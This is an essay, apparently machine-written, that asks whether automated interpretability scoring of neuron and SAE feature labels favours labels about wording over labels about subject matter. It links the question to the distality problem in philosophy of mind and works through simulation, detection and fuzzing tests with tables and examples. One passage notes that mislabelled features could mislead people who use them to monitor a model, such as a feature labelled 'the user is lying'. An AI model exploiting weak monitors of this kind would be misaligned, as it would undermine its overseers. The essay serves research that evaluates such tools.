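# Do activation-prediction scores for neuron and feature labels favour proximal content?

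## Feature labels and the difference between proximal and distal content

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what the internal parts of another respond to. Each description is a label, such as "references to rain". A third model uses the label to predict where in new text the part will respond, and the label's score measures how accurate those predictions are. Researchers use the scores to decide which labels to trust. Labelling raises an old problem in the philosophy of mind. An internal state results from a chain of causes, and a theory of what the state represents has to specify which of those causes it represents. Labels likewise differ in whether they name a word on the page or the weather it describes.

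### Features and their labels

A language model works on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might become the three tokens "stat", "istical" and "relationship". In the main phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights when the prediction is wrong.

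For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. If software splits "It is raining again" into four tokens, a neuron might have activations of 0, 0, 6.1 and 0.8. Researchers would say that the neuron fires on the third token and weakly on the fourth.

Labelling neurons one by one turned out to be awkward, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to get round this. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set:

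x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of neuron activations at one token and b is a fixed offset. Each d is a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f(x) is a number that measures how much of that pattern is present. Training penalises the SAE for errors in rebuilding x and for the sum of the f values, so most f values are zero at any given token. A feature is either a neuron or a direction that an SAE has found, and its activation is one number at each token.

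The number of things to label grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues expanded the 512 neurons of a single-layer model into as many as 131,072 features. A year later Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of up to about that size on individual layers of much larger models. Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so they built an automatic pipeline. It records activations over 10 million tokens of text and gives 40 passages of 32 tokens on which a feature fires to an explainer, the language model that writes the label. They estimated the cost at $200 for a million features. Depending on the test, a scorer, also a language model, then uses the label to predict the activation at each token, pick out the passages on which the feature fires, or judge whether the marked tokens are the right ones.

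How researchers use the scores matters as much as how they compute them. Paulo and colleagues wanted to filter out bad labels, and also proposed using the scores as feedback to train explainers, the models that write labels. Any bias in the scores would then pass into the explainers and affect the next batch of labels. Researchers also choose between rival labels for the same feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) takes 49 features that have 105 labels between them on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels, and tests whether the same label scores highest when the test passages change. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that label SAE features by repeatedly proposing, testing and refining hypotheses, so draft labels can be discarded before a person reads any of them.

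### The worm and the image of the worm

A label is naturally read as a proposal about what a feature represents. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for interpretability researchers, compares the vehicle to the lines on a map and the content to the territory. The post also collects passages from interpretability papers that use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a part of the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a dog's snout. Using "feature" only for the vehicle avoids this confusion. The feature is then in the network, its content is whatever it represents, and the label is an English phrase that may or may not state that content correctly.

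The crudest theory of content holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates a problem with this theory using T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain. These cells fire reliably when a worm comes into view, so the theory lets us say that their firing means "there's a worm". But the worm causes the firing indirectly. Light from the worm forms a worm-shaped image on the retina, and a signal then travels along the optic nerve to the cells. The image causes the firing at least as reliably as the worm does, so the theory gives no reason to prefer "there's a worm" to "there's a worm-shaped image on the retina". The distality problem is to explain why a state represents a remote cause rather than a nearer one in the same causal chain.

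On the philosopher Karen Neander's view, roughly, a state represents the thing that some mechanism has the function of responding to. Garson argues that the toad's mechanism has the function of responding both to worms and to worm-shaped images, since the toad detects worms by way of the images. Evolution alone therefore does not settle which of the two the toad's state represents.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, state the structure in terms of probability. Write D for the distal (remote) cause, P for the proximal (near) cause and S for the state. D makes P more likely, and both make S more likely, but P screens off D from S:

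Pr(S | P and D) = Pr(S | P), and Pr(S | not-P and D) = Pr(S | not-P)

Once we know whether the worm-shaped image is on the retina, learning whether a worm is present does not change the probability that the cells will fire. Someone who can see the retina therefore doesn't need to know about the worm to predict the firing.

Philosophers of perception mostly accept the distal answer. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects and not light waves or retinal images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) supports this with an example from behaviour. Someone who sees a chair across the room may walk over and sit on it, which would make no sense if the person were representing a stream of light. Philosophers still disagree about what makes the distal answer right. Artiga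 and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent informational theories still attribute content at the wrong distance.

The choice of link also determines what counts as a mistake. The encyclopedia retells the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets. The magnets pull toward magnetic north, which steers the bacteria down into low-oxygen sediment, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their death. In that case, the magnets have misrepresented if they represent the low-oxygen sediment, but they are accurate if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field.

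Roche and Sober distinguish the distality problem from the disjunction problem, which philosophers associate with Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs cause a certain belief, and so do foxes seen from far away. The fox cases are errors if the belief means "dog", but not if it means "dog or distant fox". A theory that gives every belief the second kind of content makes misrepresentation impossible. The dog and the fox are alternatives at one link of the causal chain, whereas the dog and the retinal image are different links. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem to machine learning and says that any theory of representation has to deal with it. An obvious case is the neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which might represent all four or just one of them with many errors. All four are kinds of text, so deciding between these readings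 would not solve the distality problem.

Garson also describes a dispute he calls the vertical problem. Some philosophers think the toad represents a worm, others an edible snack, and others a small elongated object moving in the direction of its long axis. They agree about which object the toad represents but disagree about which property it represents the object as having. Arguments over whether a feature is for "rain" or for "wet weather" are of this kind, and people can have them without deciding whether the feature represents words or the weather itself.

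### From rain to an activation

For a text-trained model, the chain has more steps. For example, rain falls on a street, someone notices and writes a sentence about it, the sentence ends up in a file, software splits the file into tokens, and the tokens produce an activation. For such a model, proximal content is about the tokens and their arrangement, while distal content is about the things in the world that the text is about.

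Williams calls these models text-bound because, apart from human feedback, their inputs, outputs and training consist only of text. The rain can affect the activation only through the tokens. The tokens therefore screen off the rain about as strictly as possible, since the model computes the same activation from the same weights and tokens whatever the weather.

This chain is also less reliable than the toad's. In a toad's ordinary surroundings, a worm-shaped image is decent evidence of a worm, or at least of something small and long that moves, whereas a sentence about rain is much weaker evidence of rain. A reviewer suggested to Williams that a model's states might correlate with a word like "coconut", which in turn correlates with coconuts. Williams sees an obstacle to this, because people constantly write about what is absent, past, future, merely possible, false or fictional.

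Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that the chain does not reach the world at all, using a thought experiment that Williams retells. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal to one. On this argument, models limited to text are in the same position.

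On the other side, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) draws a comparison with people today, who are causally linked to Aristotle only through historical texts and testimony but can still talk about him. It seems right that having text in the causal chain doesn't by itself rule out distal content. But the comparison gives no reason to think that any particular feature has such content, and readers of Aristotle interact with people and objects, which a text-bound model does not.

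An experiment that Williams discusses shows how hard it can be to tell proximal from distal content. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the internal activations that colour words produce in BERT and two related language models with a standard map of perceived colour similarity. They found a modest but statistically significant match. The models may represent colours, but people also use words for similar colours in similar sentences, so a model that tracked only the statistics of the words could show the same match.

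### Three kinds of label

Labels can describe different points in this chain. Suppose an explainer is given passages on which a feature fires and proposes three labels for it.

A wording label names tokens or strings: "the word rain". Anyone can check it against the passage by looking at the letters.

A subject-matter label, such as "text about rain", names what a passage is about. A reader can check the label without knowing whether the passage is true, but they need to know the language, because a passage such as "the gutters are overflowing" can be about rain without containing the word.

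A world label names a state of the world: "rain is falling". It is correct only if rain is in fact falling, and for that one has to fix a place and a time. The simplest choice is where and when the author was writing. The three come apart easily:

| Passage | Contains the word "rain" | Is about rain | Rain was falling on the author's street |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diary entry from a wet Tuesday: "Rain all morning." | yes | yes | yes |
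| A message sent from a doorway: "I'm soaked and the gutters are overflowing." | no | yes | yes |
| A novel written in a drought: "Rain fell on the harbour for nine days." | yes | yes | no |
| A reply to an invitation on a dry day: "Can I take a rain check on lunch?" | yes | no | no |
| A tax guide that its author typed during a downpour | no | no | yes |

The subject-matter label is the hard one to place. It describes the text, which puts it near the proximal end, but it identifies the text by something in the world. Mentioning rain does not make the label distal, because it fits the novel and the diary equally well and can be correct even if no rain falls anywhere.

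Real labels often fit more than one of these categories. Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a feature that fires in passages containing phrases such as "will return to about its" and "were forced to retreat". Its label begins with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions a return or reversal. The parts of speech concern the wording, while the return is something the words describe. Explainers don't usually write world labels in the strict sense, which specify a place and a time. A phrase like "rain is falling" could describe either the weather or the text, and the reader has to decide which.

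### What a bias toward proximal content would be

Label selection takes a feature, a set of candidate labels and a record of where the feature fired, and returns the label that best predicts the record. Roche and Sober study theories of content with much the same form. A purely probabilistic causal theory, as they call it, takes a set of candidate contents and the probabilities that connect them to an internal state, and determines which candidate is the state's content. So if people read the winning label as what the feature represents, they are using label selection as a theory of content, even though nobody designed it as one.

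A label can usefully describe which inputs activate a feature without being a claim about the feature's content. Bricken and colleagues ask first for this kind of description, so it is reasonable to reply that nobody should read labels as claims about content. But they also hope to use features to monitor a network, where the difference matters. Someone monitoring a feature labelled "the user is lying" will react to its activation differently than if it were labelled "text about lies", and that reaction may be wrong if the label is justified only as a description of the text.

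The question is whether selecting labels by how well they predict activations acts as a rule about content, and whether that rule favours proximal content. The rule would be biased if it tended to return the more proximal label even for features whose content is distal. Wording labels could usually score best without any such bias, because most features might really be about wording. For a text-trained model there is no agreed answer to compare against, whereas in perception everybody starts from the distal answer, so a theory that returns the retinal image has plainly failed.

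A bias toward proximal content could take two forms, which need separate evidence. In the first, labels about wording outscore labels about the world. For example, an explainer might generate both "the word rain" and "rain is falling" for the same feature, and the pipeline would drop the second because it scored lower. Researchers can test for this by scoring both kinds of label on the same features and counting how often each kind scores higher.

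The bias could instead lie in how labels are understood. If the label "rain is falling" wins, it does so with a scorer that saw only the passages, not the weather, and so could at best treat the label as "text that reports falling rain". The scorer would predict the same activations for a diary entry and for a novel containing the same sentence. If "rain is falling" and "text that reports falling rain" lead to the same predictions, they get the same score, and comparing scores can't show which is right about the feature. A pipeline could have no bias in which labels win, and every surviving label could be phrased as a fact about the world, yet the pipeline could still have tested them only as descriptions of text.

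## Simulation scoring: predicting activations token by token

How a pipeline scores labels determines whether it keeps "the word rain" or "rain is falling". Simulation scoring is the oldest of the three main tests. A language model called the simulator reads a label and predicts the feature's activation at every token of some test passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still calls their procedure the dominant framework.

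### From excerpts to a label

Bills and colleagues set out to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the first step: the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. (The course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, put the number at 50,000.)

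For each neuron, the team then gave GPT-4, the explainer, five of the excerpts on which the neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 received them as a list, with each token and its activation on one line, and wrote a short label.

Atkinson and Feucht report that strongly activating excerpts produced better labels than random excerpts did. But an explainer given only strong activations has little evidence of where the neuron is inactive, which may be one reason the labels were too broad. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that they were "overly broad".

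The layout of the excerpts can also affect the score. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token list with ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. The average simulation score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but did not change significantly with GPT-4. A bare list of tokens might lead an explainer to write labels about wording, but Lee and colleagues did not sort the labels by kind, and the gain could equally come from a prompt that is easier to read.

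### From a label to a score

The simulator, also GPT-4, receives the label and a new excerpt in which every activation is marked as unknown. At each token it assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it assigns a 50% probability to 0, 30% to 6 and 20% to 10, the prediction is 3.8. The method requires access to these probabilities. OpenAI's public interface supplied them for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 model as their simulator, as did *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

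The score is the Pearson correlation over the tokens of all the test excerpts pooled together:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the true activation at token i, pᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations. A score of 0 means there is no linear relation between them, and a negative score means the simulator tended to predict high activations where the true ones were low.

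Suppose a feature fires on the sentence "Rain has soaked everything" as follows, and a simulator makes these predictions from two labels (all the numbers are invented):

| | Rain | has | soaked | everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicted from "text about rain" | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word rain" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 3, so their deviations from the average are 6, −3, 0 and −3. The predictions from "text about rain" also average 3, with deviations of 3, −3, 3 and −3. Multiplying each pair of deviations and adding the products gives 18 + 9 + 0 + 9 = 36. The squared deviations add up to 54 for the true activations and 36 for the predictions, so the score is 36/√(54 × 36), or about 0.82. The same calculation for "the word rain" gives 60/√(54 × 75), or about 0.94.

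The wording label scores higher here only because of the activation values in this example. If the feature had fired at 6 on "soaked" instead of 3, "text about rain" would have scored 0.96 and "the word rain" 0.78. The formula doesn't inherently favour wording labels, so any advantage they have must come from where features fire, which passages are in the test, or how the simulator turns labels into predictions.

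### Top-and-random sampling

Choosing test passages is difficult because most features rarely fire. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, there is about a 94% chance that it won't fire at all in ten random 64-token excerpts (640 tokens in total). The true activations are then all zero, so the correlation is undefined.

Atkinson and Feucht give a further reason not to rely on random text. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label can predict everything they do. Bills and colleagues still wanted to know whether the method would work if that problem were solved, so they also reported top-and-random scores, for which the test set mixes excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with excerpts drawn at random. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses five of each, and the explainer has not seen the five strongly activating ones.

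Top-and-random sampling lets overly broad labels score well, whether they describe wording or subject matter. Imagine a feature that fires on "rain" only when the word follows "heavy". The strongly activating excerpts will all contain "heavy rain", while five random excerpts will rarely contain "rain". Suppose that the 640 test tokens include ten firings of equal strength and two other occurrences of "rain". The label "the word rain" wrongly predicts a firing at those two but still scores 0.91. In a large sample of ordinary text, where perhaps one "rain" in ten follows "heavy", the same label would score about 0.32.

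*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in such scores. A simulation score therefore depends on both the label and the particular set of passages used to test it.

### The scores from 2023 and the lookup table

OpenAI announced in May 2023 that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8. It said the vast majority of labels scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Scores also fell with depth. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers, and Atkinson and Feucht reported an average top-and-random score of only 0.147 in layer 10.

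Bills and colleagues got much higher scores in layer 10 by adjusting the directions they were labelling. They started from a random direction, generated a label for it, and then shifted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions. Repeating these steps raised the average score to 0.718. The score is high partly because they fitted the direction to the label, so it is weak evidence that the model relies on that direction.

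The paper's most useful comparison for the question of proximal content is with a lookup table. The table stores a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary and predicts that average wherever the token appears. It uses no label and ignores context, so it is about as proximal as a predictor can be. For example, "rain" gets the same prediction in a weather diary as in "rain check". Bills and colleagues also had GPT-4 write labels from the top entries in the table.

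If a label does no better than the table, its score is no evidence that the neuron responds to anything beyond the identity of the current token, even if the label mentions weather or law. Dan Mossing, a member of the team, found many non-trivial neurons, including neurons for similes, by looking for ones that token baselines predicted badly. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, links to a list of neurons that labels explained well and tokens did not.

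Scoring higher than the table is still weak evidence of distal content. A neuron that responds to similes must distinguish "like a lion" from "I like lions", which requires context, but that context is also text. Comparison with the table separates features that respond to single tokens from features that respond to arrangements of tokens, and both count as proximal.

The fall in scores with depth also has several possible explanations. Early neurons may simply be more closely tied to individual tokens, in which case wording labels fit them because they are correct. The test could also be harder on labels for whatever later neurons respond to. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, suggest that later features may be more complex, and that their effect on the model's output often explains them best. They applied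 the same test to SAE features and listed the first five from layer 1:

| Label | Top-and-random score |
|---|---|
| The number "5", with weaker activation on names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

The labels about a digit and a letter score highest. A bias toward wording would produce this pattern, but so could bad GPT-4 labels for the low-scoring features. The labels describe five different features, so the scores don't compare alternative labels for the same feature.

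Later work has made high scores harder to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights can get scores surprisingly similar to those from a fully trained model. The activations of a model with random weights still depend on the tokens it receives, so SAE features can score well even when the model has learned nothing.

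Bills and colleagues checked the correlation against an ablation score, which measures how well the predicted activations can replace the real ones inside the model, and found the correlation a reasonable substitute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited their labels and reported less encouraging results, even for the top 0.6% of neurons.

### Labels that lead to the same predictions

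*NeuronScope* (2026), which describes a method for labelling neurons that respond to several things, writes the score in a way that makes its main limitation easy to see. In *NeuronScope*, the score of a label E on a set of passages D is

Score(E, D) = Corr(predictions from E on D, true activations on D)

The label affects the score only through the simulator's predictions, so two labels that produce the same predictions on D get the same score, even if they mean different things. Labels can also tie when their predictions differ, because correlation ignores scale and offset. For example, a label that leads the simulator to predict 0, 4 and 8 ties with one that leads it to predict 1, 3 and 5.

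Scoring on more text can break some ties between labels. "The word rain" and "the letters r-a-i-n" score the same on passages that contain no words like "train" or "grain", but differently once such a word appears. OpenAI warned that labels with high scores could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. It also raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, the kind of text on which rival labels make different predictions, and then revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

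Adding more text does not resolve other ties. The labels "rain is falling" and "text that reports falling rain" will score the same on any passage if the simulator treats them as the same instruction. Their scores would differ only if the simulator interpreted them differently, for example by predicting lower activations under "rain is falling" for a novel, because the rain in it isn't real.

Asking people instead of a simulator doesn't remove the difficulty. Bills and colleagues worried that a label might predict activations in ways people couldn't understand, and they confirmed that people prefer the labels that score higher. This is a sensible check on whether labels are readable. But when Lee and colleagues had people rate labels, the raters also worked from a display of the neuron's activations on text, so they were no better able than the simulator to check facts outside the text, such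 as whether it had been raining.

Labels with different predictions can also be hard to rank. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* compared rival Neuronpedia labels on two sets of passages, and the same label scored best on both for 36 of 49 features. The preprint also split each set in half, and the halves disagreed about the best label 25% of the time for one set and 31% for the other, about as often as the two full sets disagreed. With around ten short passages per feature, the choice between rival labels depends partly on chance, and a small bias toward either kind of label would be hard to detect.

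### Finding the passage and finding the token

To predict activations well, a simulator has to get two things right: which passages the feature fires in, and which tokens within them it fires on. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* shows that the score splits exactly into a part for each:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

The term before the plus sign is the within-passage part, where r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after each passage's average is subtracted from both. The term after the plus sign is the between-passage part, where r_b is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages, weighted by passage length. The square of the correlation ratio η is the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η̂ is the same ratio for the predictions.

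Suppose a simulator can identify which passages matter but not which tokens within them, so it predicts a single value for all the tokens in a passage. Its predictions vary only between passages, so η̂ is 1 and the within-passage part is zero. Its score is r_b · η, which can't exceed η.

If we add a second passage to the rain example, "The meeting starts soon", on which the feature does not fire, the average activation over all eight tokens becomes 1.5 and the squared deviations add up to 72. The difference between the passage averages accounts for 8 × 1.5² = 18 of this, so η² is 18/72 = 0.25 and η is 0.5.

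| Label and how the simulator applies it | Predictions for the rain sentence | Within | Between | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word rain" | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.756 | 0.189 | 0.945 |
| "Text about rain", applied to the words that suggest rain | 6, 0, 6, 0 | 0.577 | 0.289 | 0.866 |
| "Text about rain", applied to the whole passage | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In every case, the simulator predicts zero throughout the meeting sentence. "Text about rain" scores either 0.866 or 0.5, depending on how the simulator spreads the activation over the passage. The label doesn't specify how to spread it, since every word of the sentence about rain is part of a text about rain. "The word rain" leaves much less to the simulator's judgment.

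A label that describes passages could still score close to 1 if the feature fired about equally on every token of the passages it describes. Most real neurons don't fire that way. The average η was 0.288 across 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled, measured on their top-and-random excerpts. For a neuron with that η, differences between passages account for only about 8% of the variance.

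The ceiling of 0.288 for labels that describe passages is well above the average score of the actual labels. On the same neurons, GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160 on average. A rule that predicted 1 for every token in the five strongest excerpts and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227, and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. The rule had an unfair advantage, because OpenAI's files list those five excerpts first and GPT-4 did not see that order. The author also chose the rule after seeing the data. Even so, the result means that a subject-matter label could beat the average label without locating individual tokens, if it let the simulator pick out the five strongest excerpts.

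The choice of simulator can also change how much differences between passages contribute to the score. The preprint tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, on the same 400 neurons with the same labels. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that gain came from the between-passage part and only 0.010 from the within-passage part. The preprint found no advantage for Jev when it compared only how well the two simulators ranked the tokens, ignoring the sizes of the predictions. Switching a pipeline from GPT-4 to Jev would therefore raise its scores mostly because Jev was better at separating one passage from another.

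The balance was different on ordinary text. For each of 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, the preprint took 64-token windows from web pages, usually five containing a firing and five at random, and varied where in the window the firing fell. Jev scored 0.331 on these windows but only 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features, so the score depended on the labels' content. Differences within windows contributed 0.285 of the 0.331 and differences between windows 0.045, so about 86% of the score came from finding the right tokens inside a window. η was 0.166, so a label that identified the right windows but not the right tokens within them could have scored no more than that.

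These figures show that token placement can make up most of a score even when half the passages are random. The two tests used different models and different passages, so the figures don't show that SAE features are generally more closely tied to tokens than neurons are.

The position of the firing can matter more than the label. Neuronpedia's stored snippets are 17 tokens long, and the preprint found that for 500 random features, 91.3% of the activating snippets had their strongest activation on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest scored 0.732 without using any label. On the windows cut from web pages, the same trick scored 0.003. (The preprint also finds shortcuts of this kind in fuzzing tests, where they depend on which tokens are marked.)

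*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* gives a ceiling only for passages, but the same algebra gives one for words if we group the test tokens by spelling instead. A predictor that gives each word, such as "rain", the same value wherever it occurs can score at most the correlation ratio for that grouping. The lookup table of Bills and colleagues would reach this ceiling if its averages came from the test passages. Comparing the two ceilings for each neuron would show whether labels that name single tokens have a higher maximum score than labels that describe whole passages.

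Simulation scoring therefore rewards labels that make it possible to predict where in a passage a feature will fire. Wording labels usually do this and subject-matter labels often don't, so wording labels have an advantage whenever a feature fires on only a few tokens in a passage. This advantage comes from precision about tokens, which is different from proximal content. For example, "names of cities that flood often" picks out particular tokens, even though applying it takes knowledge of the world. A label can also be purely about wording and still describe whole passages, as "text written entirely in capital letters" does.

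## Detection and fuzzing: judging passages and marked tokens

Simulation scoring requires a prediction of how strongly the feature fires on every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads a label and picks out the passages on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A label like "text about rain" loses points in simulation when it doesn't make clear which tokens the feature fires on. Detection avoids this problem because the scorer judges whole passages, but the problem can return in fuzzing because the scorer judges marked tokens.

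### Labels as yes-or-no rules

The argument for yes-or-no questions starts from how rarely SAE features fire. Paulo and colleagues reason that most of the variance in a feature's activation comes from whether it fires at all. A rule that predicts the average firing strength when the feature fires, and zero otherwise, could then capture most of the variance. How much it captures depends on how much the strength varies. If a feature fires on a share p of tokens, and its firings have mean m and standard deviation s, a perfect rule of this kind captures this share of the variance:

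(1 − p)·m² / [(1 − p)·m² + s²]

When p is tiny, the share is 80% if s is half of m and 50% if s equals m. These shares correspond to simulation scores of about 0.89 and 0.71. The argument therefore works well for features that fire at a fairly constant strength, but less well for those whose strength varies a lot.

EleutherAI, the research group where three of the four authors worked, had described both tests in July 2024. It gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall, because it covers nearly every passage on which the feature fires, but low precision, because it also covers many others. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses the passages with "won't". EleutherAI wanted tests that would penalise both mistakes.

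Cost was another motive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

### How the two tests work

For each feature, EleutherAI's detection test used 50 passages on which the feature fires and 20 random passages on which it doesn't. Five of the 50 came from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, so weak firings counted as much as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 passages of each kind. The scorer sees five shuffled passages at a time, with no tokens marked, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each passage.

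In the prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer that it is a linguistics researcher and that the label is "a certain feature of text", such as male pronouns. Under these instructions, a scorer given the label "rain is falling" should treat it as a description of the passage, not of the weather.

The score is usually balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages that get a yes + share of other passages that get a no)

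Balanced accuracy corrects for the unequal numbers of passages. A scorer that always answers yes would judge 50 of EleutherAI's 70 passages correctly, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

In fuzzing, double angle brackets mark some of the tokens, and the scorer should answer yes only if every marked token fits the label. The prompt includes worked examples with a label about positions in American football. One passage has "tight end" correctly marked. Another, about offensive line coaches, has "about" and "men" marked, so the right answer is no even though the topic fits.

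The difficulty of fuzzing depends on where the wrong marks go. EleutherAI put them on the wrong tokens of passages where the feature fires. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs put them in passages where the feature doesn't fire at all, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* describes. The current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, does the same. A scorer can often reject marks in such passages just by noticing that the passage is about something else.

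Paulo and colleagues also tried surprisal scoring and embedding scoring, neither of which requires the scorer to answer questions. Surprisal scoring measures whether a label helps a language model predict the text of passages that activate the feature more than it helps with other passages. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into vectors and measures whether the label is closer to the activating passages than to the others.

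### Which passage and which token

Suppose a feature fires on the word "it" in sentences about the weather, such as "it is raining", and nowhere else. The test has 50 passages on which the feature fires and 20 random passages. None of the random passages is about the weather, but eight contain the word "it". For fuzzing, there are 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones, and no wrong mark falls on "it". If the scorer applies each label consistently, the balanced accuracies are as follows:

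| Label | Detection | Fuzzing, wrong marks in weather passages | Fuzzing, wrong marks in other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word it" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Text about the weather", accepting any token in such a text | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "The word it in text about the weather" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A pipeline choosing between the first two labels would keep the subject-matter label with detection and the wording label with EleutherAI's version of fuzzing. If the wrong marks were in other passages, the two labels would score the same on fuzzing. Fuzzing therefore favours wording labels only when the scorer has to tell tokens apart within passages on the same topic.

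EleutherAI reported that fuzzing "utterly fails" on wrongly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer. A scorer that accepts nearly every mark will score close to 0.5 regardless of what the label names, so this version of fuzzing may not measure token-level judgments well, even though it requires them.

Paulo and colleagues report that labels which identify tokens but not contexts can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially when the tokens are common. One feature in Gemma 2 9b, a language model from Google, fires on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because Magento…". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked, the scorer correctly identified it as the kind of verb the label described. Without marks, the scorer missed passages on which the feature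 fired and selected others on which it didn't, including one that contained "is better in the long run".

Fuzzing can also be much less demanding than simulation. A label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Simulation required predicting which parts of an address the feature fired on, while fuzzing mostly required distinguishing marked links from marked text that wasn't a link.

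The same division appears across the 800 labels that Paulo and colleagues scored with every method. They used Spearman correlation, which compares how two scores rank the labels. Simulation scores had a correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Embedding and surprisal scores, which concern whole passages, had correlations of 0.71 and 0.62 with detection but 0.28 and 0.15 with simulation.

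Two cases in the paper come close to a direct comparison of wording and subject matter, because each has two labels for the same feature. The explainer produced one label from only the strongest activations and the other from a sample of the whole range.

| Feature | Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | The concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
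| "Buffer" | Words for separation such as "buffers", and also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Descriptions of food or of events that involve food | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

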